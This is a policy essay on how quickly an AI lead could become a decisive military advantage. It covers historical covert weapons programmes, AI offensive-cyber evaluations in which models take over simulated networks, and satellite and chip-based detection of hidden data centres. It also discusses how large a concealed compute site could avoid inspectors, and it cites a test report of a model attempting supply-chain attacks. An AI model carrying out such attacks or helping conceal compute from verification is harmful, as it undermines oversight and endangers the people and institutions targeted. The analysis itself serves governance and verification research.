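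Technical progress has moved uranium enrichment towards the top of this table. Milan, summarising work by the physicist R. Scott Kemp, writes that by the 1960s a few dozen technicians with one diesel generator could run a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and made enough material for one bomb a year. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concludes that such plants are "enormously difficult" to detect. He told MIT News that his team had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. His study is strong evidence about how easily states can build centrifuges, but it did not measure how often anyone found the hidden ones. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* reports that nobody has deployed a robust system for detecting such plants remotely, partly because simple countermeasures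 would defeat it.

Even when a programme is well known, outsiders often get the timing wrong. In 1969 the British government's Joint Intelligence Committee promised ministers six months' warning of an Indian nuclear test in the atmosphere and longer for a full-scale underground one, but added that India could stage a mere demonstration at short notice. India exploded its first device in May 1974, and the warning never came. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, found that more information about a country's intentions did not in itself make the assessments more accurate. It also found that agencies did not usually exaggerate the danger unless they expected an arms race. This exception matters for AI because many people in Washington and Beijing already talk about a race.

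### What gave programmes away

The table brings the cases together. The sizes and delays are approximate.

| Programme | Size | Who was in the dark | How they found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 130,000 people | Germany | The bombing of Hiroshima | 3 years |
| Soviet bomb | Hundreds of thousands of people, many of them prisoners | The United States, about the timing | Fallout from the first test | 6–7 years |
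| Enigma codebreaking | 10,000 people | Germany | Accounts published after the war | Over 30 years |
| Biopreparat | 30,000 people | Western governments, about the scale | A defector | 15 years |
| F-117 | 50 aircraft by 1988 | The public | An official announcement | 7 years from first flight |
| Iraqi enrichment | Thousands of people | The IAEA and Western governments | Inspections after a war | 10 years |
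| Syrian reactor | One building | The IAEA | Israeli spying and bombing | 6 years |
| Natanz | 47,000 centrifuges planned | The IAEA | Western intelligence or dissidents | 2 years |
| Fordow | 3,000 centrifuges | The IAEA | Western intelligence | 4 years |

Whether a programme needed special materials is a better guide to whether it stayed secret than its size. Biopreparat was one of the largest programmes and stayed hidden for 15 years, while Israel found a single Syrian building in six. Most of the discoveries involved plants that make enriched uranium or plutonium, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) notes that monitors have long concentrated on these materials for this reason. Codebreakers needed no special materials, and Biopreparat used the same supplies as a drug company. Data centres and chips are the only input to AI research with a notable physical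 footprint, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which judges such research harder to detect than past weapons programmes.

A weapons test can answer a question that years of spying have left open, as the first Soviet atomic test did in 1949, but only if rivals can detect it from a distance. The F-117 stealth aircraft flew hundreds of times without revealing much. The Soviet Union tested germ weapons on animals on an island in the Aral Sea, where nobody from abroad could sample the air.

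Civilian cover works best when the civilian and military versions of a plant look alike and inspectors are not allowed inside. Inspections make a declared plant a poor place to cheat. Gary Samore, a former White House official, told The Daily Beast that the IAEA would detect within weeks if Iran misused a declared enrichment plant, so Iran would be much safer building a bomb at a secret one.

Whether a programme stays secret also depends heavily on whether anyone is looking, and for what. Several intelligence agencies watched Iran closely for years and found Natanz and Fordow before either had made material for a bomb. Iraq's calutrons escaped notice partly because analysts thought no sensible country would use them. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee town where the Manhattan Project enriched its uranium, would have been obvious from the air, but Germany had no aircraft that could photograph it and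 little reason to try.

The number of people in a secret programme matters chiefly because any of them may talk. Los Alamos had four known spies over about two years, when perhaps 2,000 people there knew enough to be useful. That is one spy for every 1,000 person-years. Biopreparat had one important defector in its first 15 years, or one for every 450,000 person-years. For a secret team of 100 people working for three years, the chance that at least one of them gives the secret away is about 26% at the Los Alamos rate and less than 0.1% at the Biopreparat rate.

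Both rates are crude. Few of Biopreparat's staff could travel abroad, and most knew only their own part of the work. Los Alamos recruited in a hurry while the Soviet Union was a wartime ally, and some of the laboratory's scientists sympathised with communism. But even at the higher rate, a small team would have roughly a three-in-four chance of keeping its secret for three years.

### The missing cases

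Every programme in the table eventually became public, so the table can't show how many never did. It also understates how long secrets last, because those that have lasted longest may still be secret. Historians identified the fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, more than seventy years after he worked there. The table is also biased in the other direction, because governments that expected a rival to catch them may never have started a secret programme. A decision not to start one leaves even less evidence than a hidden factory.

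Baker gives good reasons to think that few successful nuclear weapons programmes are missing from the historical record. A state that wants to deter its enemies or gain prestige has to let others know that it has the bomb, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them, and announced all this in 1993.

These reasons apply much less to covert capabilities, whose owners would lose their advantage by revealing them. From 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world. Some customers were suspicious, and in 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen. Even so, countries kept buying the machines for years, and the full details came out only in 2020, when journalists obtained the CIA's history of the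 operation.

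## How far AI could shorten the path from idea to fielded capability

The longer a weapon takes to build, the more time rivals have to discover it and respond. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Pentagon's major programmes take just over 12 years on average to reach "initial operational capability", the point at which some units have a minimum usable version. Equipping the full force takes longer.

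The 43 programmes that had reached this point took an average of 132 months. Another 17 expect to average 149 months, and they will probably take longer, because several have delayed important tests without changing their final dates. The average also leaves out six programmes that have yet to set a new date, most of them after long delays. The military services began reforming their procedures in 2025, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published in December 2026, warns that the reforms may miss their goals.

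### Where the years go

A weapons programme combines several kinds of work, and AI would help with some far more than others. Pimpale expects the earliest gains in software, followed by circuit design. He is less sure about mechanical design, because current models reason poorly about physical objects. He thinks AI companies could fix this by paying for better training data, though. AI could also help with coordination, since teams on a large project often don't know what other teams have learned.

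Software is already a common cause of delay, so faster programming would help, but it would not solve every problem. The Pentagon spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on OCX, a control system for GPS satellites that is mainly software, before the air force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling it. GAO had found, among other problems, that the developers did not act on user feedback.

Testing, production, training and integration with existing forces are harder to speed up, because they depend on physical work and people. Engineers have to fly a missile or take a sonar to sea, for example, and repeat the trial after each failure. In an interview for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by OpenAI, former US navy secretary Richard Danzig compared the armed forces to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". He thought that how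 well they absorbed AI would matter more than the technology itself.

Governments can work much faster when they want to. The table compares today's programmes with some well-known rush jobs. The dates are approximate, and what counts as finished varies slightly between projects.

| Programme | From start to first use or service | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GBU-28 "bunker buster" bomb | January to February 1991 | 5 weeks |
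| U-2 spy plane | Late 1954 to July 1956 | 20 months |
| P-51 Mustang fighter | April 1940 to early 1942 | Under 2 years |
| American atomic bomb | 1942 to 1945 | 3 years |
| Polaris submarine missile | December 1956 to November 1960 | 4 years |
| 43 current US programmes already in service | Various | 11 years on average |
| F-35 fighter | 2001 to 2015 | 14 years |

Most of the fast programmes reused existing hardware. Engineers made the first GBU-28 casings from old artillery barrels and borrowed the guidance system from another bomb. To get Polaris to sea quickly, the US Navy accepted a shorter range than it wanted, and its shipbuilder cut a half-built attack submarine in two to insert a section for the missiles. The atomic bomb was the exception. The government paid to develop several ways of making the explosive material in parallel because nobody knew which would work.

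Recent experience fits this pattern. Programmes on the Pentagon's fast track are supposed to finish within five years. The F-15EX, an updated version of a fighter from the 1970s, entered the track with mature technology and reached full production in time. But 18 of the 40 programmes that joined between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, and GAO found that many of these struggled to produce anything the armed forces could use. Satellites that look for submarine wakes would also start with immature technology.

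So the 12-year average is a poor guide to what a determined government could do, even without AI. A government that believed it was close to world domination would probably run its weapons programs more like the Manhattan Project than the F-35 program.

### The parts that don't speed up

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The rest takes as long as before, so it accounts for more and more of the running time as processors are added. Pimpale applies this principle, known as Amdahl's law, to weapons development. He argues that even infinitely capable AI would at some point stop speeding up a weapons programme, because people could not run the experiments fast enough.

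If a programme takes T years, and each stage has a share f of that time and becomes s times faster, the new total is

T × (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + f₃/s₃).

In a hypothetical 12-year programme, AI makes design ten times faster, testing twice as fast and production one and a half times as fast. For simplicity, design includes software, and production includes training and integration.

| Stage | Share of the time | Years now | Speed-up | Years with AI |
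|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 40% | 4.8 | 10 times | 0.5 |
| Testing | 25% | 3.0 | 2 times | 1.5 |
| Production | 35% | 4.2 | 1.5 times | 2.8 |
| Whole programme | 100% | 12.0 | 2.5 times | 4.8 |

About 4.8 years remain. If AI made design instantaneous but did nothing for the other stages, the programme would still take 7.2 years.

Better AI designers would save little more time after this. Doubling the design speed-up from 10 to 20 would save another three months, while raising the production speed-up from 1.5 to 2 would save more than eight. A country with slightly worse AI and much better factories could therefore finish first.

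The shares and speed-ups are illustrative, and the answer changes with them. If design took 60% of the time, testing 15% and production 25%, the same speed-ups would cut the total to 3.6 years. If the shares were 20%, 30% and 50%, the total would be 6 years. A crash programme would be shorter even without AI. If it took four years, and had the second set of shares because its managers had already cut design work to a minimum, AI would reduce it to about two years.

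The formula also assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one ends. Managers can save time by starting production early, but they may then have to rebuild what they've made. The US Navy began building its Constellation-class frigates before it had finished designing them. In November 2025, after years of trouble with the design, it cut the order from 20 ships to two.

Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so that ten years bring a century's worth of advances. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. In this scenario, before the last of them went on its first patrol, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

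Even if AI compressed a century of science into ten years, it would not produce a century's worth of working sensors in that time, because someone would still have to build them and put them in the sea. This limit, an example of Amdahl's law, also applies to the defender, perhaps more severely. An attacker can add new sensors in batches, while a navy that has ordered twelve submarines is committed to the design for decades.

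### Could AI speed up the slow parts too?

People who expect faster conversion think the estimated speed-ups for testing and production are too modest. They argue, for example, that simulation could replace most physical tests. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and relies partly on supercomputers to check that its warheads still work. However, the scientists who built those simulations could compare them with the results of more than 1,000 earlier explosions. Nobody has a comparable record for a satellite that hunts for a rival's quietest submarines, and the rival would not make those submarines available for tests.

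The Pentagon has made little use of simulation so far. Only four of the 48 programmes GAO asked about this had tested or planned to test a complete digital prototype in a simulated operating environment. At least 30 of 41 had tested or planned to test a physical one. Programme managers said that digital models were expensive to set up and that secret work on isolated computer networks made it hard to share data. AI could do much of the modelling, but it would not remove the need for secrecy. Simulation therefore seems likely to reduce the number of failed tests well before programmes can skip the final ones.

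Robots might also build the factories. Davidson estimates that the stock of robots and machines might double about once a year after AGI. Growth that fast would transform military production. A state that already had millions of robots could begin its weapons programme with production almost solved, but having to build them first would add years to its conversion time.

History suggests that ordinary mobilisation can achieve a good deal without robots. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, completed its first B-24 there in the autumn of 1942, and was making roughly one an hour by 1944. But even a rich industrial company with a government's full support needed about three years to reach its best rate.

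If both arguments were right, and testing and production each became five times faster, the 12-year programme would take 1.9 years. This is close to the lower end of Pimpale's range of two to five years for a disarming strike, and the 4.8 years in the first calculation is close to the upper end. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although Pimpale's programme involves several systems at once and would take as long as the slowest one.

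The most convincing reply is that some advantages need no new hardware. Software could make existing missiles more accurate, or find launchers in satellite pictures that analysts have never had time to study. Without the production stage, the estimate falls to two years, or to six months if a commander is willing to use software that hasn't been tested in the field. Military software can also be slow to arrive, as OCX was. But OCX had to replace a system that millions of people rely on, while a tool that searches old satellite pictures can be useful even if it still makes mistakes.

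### Why cyber attack is different

A cyberweapon has almost no production stage, and much of the testing can happen on copies of the target's software. If an AI can already attack networks when it finishes training, turning that skill into a fielded capability may take little longer than choosing targets and breaking into them. Public evidence about AI's military skills is also strongest for cyberattacks.

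Much of the evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before release. In one test, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

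AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the following month, a newer version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones and in 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower, a second network that imitates industrial equipment. No one was defending either network, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute also estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that the two newest models exceeded even this trend. The recent part of the trend is uncertain because the institute had only six tasks of eight hours or more.

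AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with up-to-date protections and no deliberately planted way in. It expected the network to defeat every model released in 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took control of the protected research systems in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

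Twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. The attempts were all against the same network, so they show that the model is reliable there but provide much less evidence about how many other networks it could break into.

The simulation was easier than a real target. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. The testers had switched off one important protection for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were off. AISI still regards the results as a minimum, since a larger budget, better tools or a skilled human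 operator might have improved them.

OpenAI had already reached a similar view of its own model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, its post *Path to Astra* described the model as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework reserves this level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Companies have commercial reasons to call their models powerful, but this label also obliged OpenAI to restrict what it could sell.

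An outside test had more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded against some browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges and never broke into a fully hardened target. The best-protected military systems are presumably more like those hardened targets than like an ordinary company's network.

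Criminals and states are already using AI in cyberattacks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received more reports of such attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may be because victims have become better at recognising the use of AI or more willing to blame it.

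### From a break-in to a decisive advantage

None of this shows that a cyberattack could disable a country for long. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments blamed on Russia, crippled the shipping company Maersk, but Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. The British attack disrupted some of the department's online services for days. An attacker with far better AI could hit thousands of organisations at once and return after each repair, which might overwhelm the people doing the repairs. But nobody has tested whether it would, and AISI's simulations stop when the model gains control of the network, before any damage or recovery.

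Lasting damage usually requires destroying equipment, which brings back some of the slow physical work. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware that wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009–10, though within a year or two Iran was enriching more uranium than before the attack. The plant was not connected to the internet, so the malware probably arrived on a portable drive. The United States and Israel, widely believed to have made it, reportedly spent several years on the work and tested it on real centrifuges. AI could have written the code much faster, but someone would still have had to obtain centrifuges for testing and get the malware into the building.

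Nuclear command networks would be harder still to attack. Stuxnet shows that isolated networks can be breached, but its makers needed to succeed at only one plant and could accept being discovered afterwards. An attacker who wants to prevent nuclear retaliation has to disable several independent systems at once, without rehearsing on any of them. No public test of an AI model resembles this. Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the Zero Energy results don't even show that a model could evade "a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

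Defenders can also use AI. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models had four or five months earlier, according to an AISI study covered in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025. AISI cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly. Defenders also have to fix the vulnerabilities their AI finds. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, but hospitals, power stations and armies rarely come close to that.

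A surprise cyberattack by the leader looks increasingly plausible as a way to cause enormous disruption, but much less plausible as a way to gain a decisive strategic advantage on its own. It would probably have to be combined with something that made the effects permanent before the victim recovered, such as a disarming strike or a seizure of power.

### Ranking the routes

The table ranks the main routes by conversion time, measured from when an actor has a large enough AI lead. The figures for a disarming strike come from Pimpale and those for economic dominance from Sytsma's simulations. The other figures are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

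| Route | Conversion time | How uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on ordinary civilian networks | Days to months | Low for breaking in, high for how long the damage would last |
| Seizing power from inside a company or government | Months to years | Very high, since no AI-assisted case exists |
| Better software for existing weapons and sensors | 6 months to 2 years | Moderate, but the gain may be too small to be decisive |
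| Cyberattack on isolated nuclear command networks | 1 to several years | Very high, because nearly all the evidence is secret |
| Large force of autonomous drones | 1 to 3 years | Moderate, with Ukraine as a guide |
| Disarming strike with new sensors and a missile shield | 2 to 5 years | High, and possibly more than 10 years if testing and production stay slow |
| Economic dominance | About 10 years, or 3 in the fastest simulations | High, since it nearly always requires an intelligence explosion |

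The estimate for drones is based on Ukraine's production, which grew from a few thousand in 2022 to more than a million in 2024, although most needed human pilots and many parts came from China. The estimate for seizing power is little better than a guess, because the time would depend on how quickly a small group could win over or deceive the people around it.

If the United States is seven months ahead of China, as Pimpale estimates, it could prepare a cyberattack on civilian networks and perhaps improve some military software before China had equivalent AI, but it could not build a fleet of submarine-hunting satellites in that time. The slower routes to a decisive advantage require the leader to stay ahead for years, or to gain so much from a brief lead that catching up in AI no longer helps the rival.

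The table's order is more reliable than its numbers, but it would change if robots were already plentiful when the programme began, since drones and satellites could then be ready almost as soon as the software to run them. It would also change if a state had spent years building satellites, interceptors and drones for other reasons. That state might need only better software to turn them into a disarming force, which could cut its conversion time from years to months.

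## What outsiders can see of a leading AI project

If a state already had the hardware for a disarming strike, its rivals would have to get their warning from the AI project itself. The largest AI data centres are very hard to miss, because they can draw as much electricity as a big city and anyone can buy satellite pictures of them. Finding out what the computers inside are doing matters more and is much harder.

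### From cooling fans to computing power

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, ranks the largest AI data centres by IT power, the electricity their computing hardware can draw. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November with about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis came second and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, third.

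Epoch's analysts usually learn of a site from the news, a company announcement or another database, and then look for it in overhead images. When they read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite pictures of the county for newly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon data centre in Indiana. Large cooling units, rows of diesel generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

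The cooling units also indicate its size, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

IT power = (capacity of each cooling unit × number of units) / overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans at 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which works out at about 212 megawatts.

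The next step is to estimate the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead).

This second overhead covers the rest of the servers and the network, and is a factor of about 1.74 for one common Nvidia design. A building with 100 megawatts of IT power would therefore hold about 57,000 chips that use a kilowatt each. Epoch converts the result into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would give the same performance. If each chip performed as well as two H100s, the building would have about 115,000 H100-equivalents.

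The chips aren't visible in satellite images, so Epoch AI often infers their type from what the owner was buying a few months earlier. The type makes a big difference, as the figures for the top three sites on Epoch's data-centre page show. The last column comes from simple division.

| Data centre | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
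| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |

New Carlisle has the most power of the three sites but the least computing capacity, presumably because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips. The ranking by power is also uncertain. Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle probably has between about 740 and 1,450 megawatts.

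The analysts have made larger errors along the way. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Epoch therefore compares several kinds of evidence where possible. For Abilene it had six, including the gas turbines and the substations, and the resulting estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power per building.

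Permits can reveal plans for a data center before satellite images show much. In the United States, a company usually needs an air-quality permit for its backup generators, and the application may list every building it plans to construct. The biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a rival that watches for land clearing could have a year or more of notice. But plans change, and many governments don't publish permits. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check.

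Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, but the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are American. Governments can presumably see more, since they also have spies, intercepted messages and more powerful satellites. Even a government with little or no intelligence service could learn roughly how big the largest American sites are and when they will open.

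### How large a data centre could stay hidden?

The easiest way for a state to conceal a data centre would be to keep it small. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can mostly find sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) if nobody has tried to hide them. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks like that on the roof of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

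The 10-megawatt threshold comes from one open study, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Power records are of limited help at this scale because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, like data centres, use electricity at a steady rate day and night.

Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the upper end of that range to be difficult to achieve. They also set a rough upper limit by counting chips. In the data they used, the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Many of the other 4.5 million probably have ordinary owners too, which leaves perhaps a million unaccounted for. But tracing a chip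 to its owner doesn't reveal which building it is in.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. It studied covert projects for Plan A, its scenario for an American and Chinese agreement on AI, and estimated that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If the missing 1.5% came from the 20.2 million above, it would be about 300,000 chips, enough to fill several hidden sites. The group says in *Additional Research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

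A hidden site also needs power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. Reactors on aircraft carriers can generate that much, so the paper suggests that a state might be able to power such a site without using the public grid. New Carlisle can draw about eight times as much, and a site as large as the current leaders would be much harder to power this way.

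A more exotic option is to hide a data center on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that cooling and powering 100,000 H100-equivalents under water would be manageable, and that satellites would probably not detect the site's heat once it was running. The main obstacle is maintenance. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, and technicians could not walk in to replace failed parts.

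Building an undersea data centre would also be conspicuous. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, the nearest equivalent to the sealed hulls it would need. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables, and they normally broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to put a secret data centre underground or disguise it as a factory.

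How long a secret data center would stay useful depends on how fast others are building. In September 2024, Colossus 1 held the world record with a capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Two years later, that was 9% of the capacity of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a hidden site the size of Colossus 1 would have less than 1% of the capacity of the largest open site after another two years. Its owner could keep adding chips, but each delivery would give outsiders another chance to notice the site.

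A secret data centre is therefore a poor way to win an open race. It would be more dangerous under an agreement that had stopped everyone else's AI development, because a small site could then be the only one making progress. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so the same hidden site would become more useful over time.

### Checking limits on computing

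Researchers have published several proposals for policing an international agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, separates checking that known computers are being used as their owners declared from checking that there are no undeclared ones. It suggests inspections, cameras in data centres, documents from suppliers and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers and chip records could still reveal cheating if the computers were split among many small sites.

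Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and think governments could keep track of new chips fairly well, because so few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds all the machines that print the most advanced designs, and three firms make the fast memory the chips require. They expect governments to fail first at finding chips that a state hid before it signed an agreement.

Whether this failure matters depends on how strict the limit is. Four of the eight proposals cap the total computation used to train a model, at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). The calculation below, which is not from any of the proposals, shows how soon a hidden site could exceed each limit. It assumes that an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice.

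| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 days | 5 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 35 hours | 15 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 4 hours | 35 hours | 5 months |

Inspectors who could find every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents would have a good chance of enforcing the loosest limit but almost no chance of enforcing the strictest. Someone could exceed 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that someone evading the limits might also link many small sites over the internet. MIRI favours an international halt to advanced AI development.

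*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, estimates that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special monitoring hardware and set up a data centre that both sides trusted, where they could check each other's records without exposing secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that simple totals, such as the share of computing used to train new models rather than run existing ones, won't be enough. These schemes require the inspected country to cooperate, and it would have little reason to do so during an uncontrolled race.

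### What the buildings don't reveal

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief by scientific advisers, recommends monitoring computing power partly because it is easier to observe than data or algorithms. But a leading project could hide its work inside a known data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think the largest programme someone might conceal elsewhere would use 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is 9% of Colossus 2's capacity. A rival who studied Colossus 2 every day could miss a programme of that size, because the sites Epoch tracks typically run at 60–80% of their capacity, and estimates of that capacity may be off by 40%.

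Outsiders often don't know who is using a data centre. AI companies rent computers from firms such as Amazon and Oracle, usually on secret terms, and several customers may share a site. Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, although a competitor, SpaceXAI, owns it. A rival that counted chips by owner would misjudge who was ahead.

Better algorithms are even harder for outsiders to see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, uses DeepSeek's cheap R1 model as its example, because officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. This is good evidence that intelligence agencies can miss a gain in efficiency, but weaker evidence that they would miss a decisive lead, because DeepSeek caught up with the leaders rather than passing them, and it announced the result itself.

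Flerov inferred that the Americans had a bomb programme because papers had stopped appearing. His method would be difficult to use on AI companies now, because most of the leading ones already keep the details of their research private and another that stopped publishing wouldn't stand out. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published GPT-3's design and training recipe in 2020 and that Google published detailed research on the effects of scale in 2022. It recommends that companies return to this kind of openness.

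The models a company sells are also an unreliable guide to its abilities. In October 2026, OpenAI's post *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts written by a model the company had not released. Many included proofs that a computer could check line by line, though OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain mistakes. Anyone who judged OpenAI by its public models would have underestimated its ability in mathematics.

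The manuscripts show that a company can have a considerably better model than the public knows about, and that outsiders may learn of it only when the company decides to tell them. They don't show how far ahead the unreleased model was in other subjects, and mathematical skill is not itself a military capability. OpenAI had an obvious reason to publicise a success in mathematics, but it would have less reason to publicise a model that was unusually good at finding submarines. The UK's AI Security Institute sees some models earlier, but only those a company chooses to submit.

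### The figures that would help

The most useful evidence is in the companies' own records. The share of AI research that AI systems do themselves would be the closest thing to a direct measure of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic has published such a figure, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although its own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". Each company uses its own definition, so nobody can tell from these statements which is further along.

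Knowing the pace of a company's internal progress would help outsiders tell whether its lead is steady or growing. They can see when it releases models, but the delay between finishing a model and releasing it may change. Suppose a company normally releases its models three months after finishing them, then holds one back for nine. Rivals would think it had slowed down by six months, perhaps while its research was speeding up. If companies disclosed when they first reached each capability, outsiders could correct for this.

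The amount of computing a company uses internally may be the hardest of these figures to manipulate, because chip logs and electricity bills record it. A sharp rise would suggest that the company expected more from its own research than from paying customers. Unless the company releases the figure, outsiders have to estimate it by subtracting what customers seem to use from what the data centres could supply, and both numbers are rough.

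Independent evaluators working inside the companies could check all three. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same. It is far less clear what access the evaluators have had since, so outsiders should not yet rely on them for warning.

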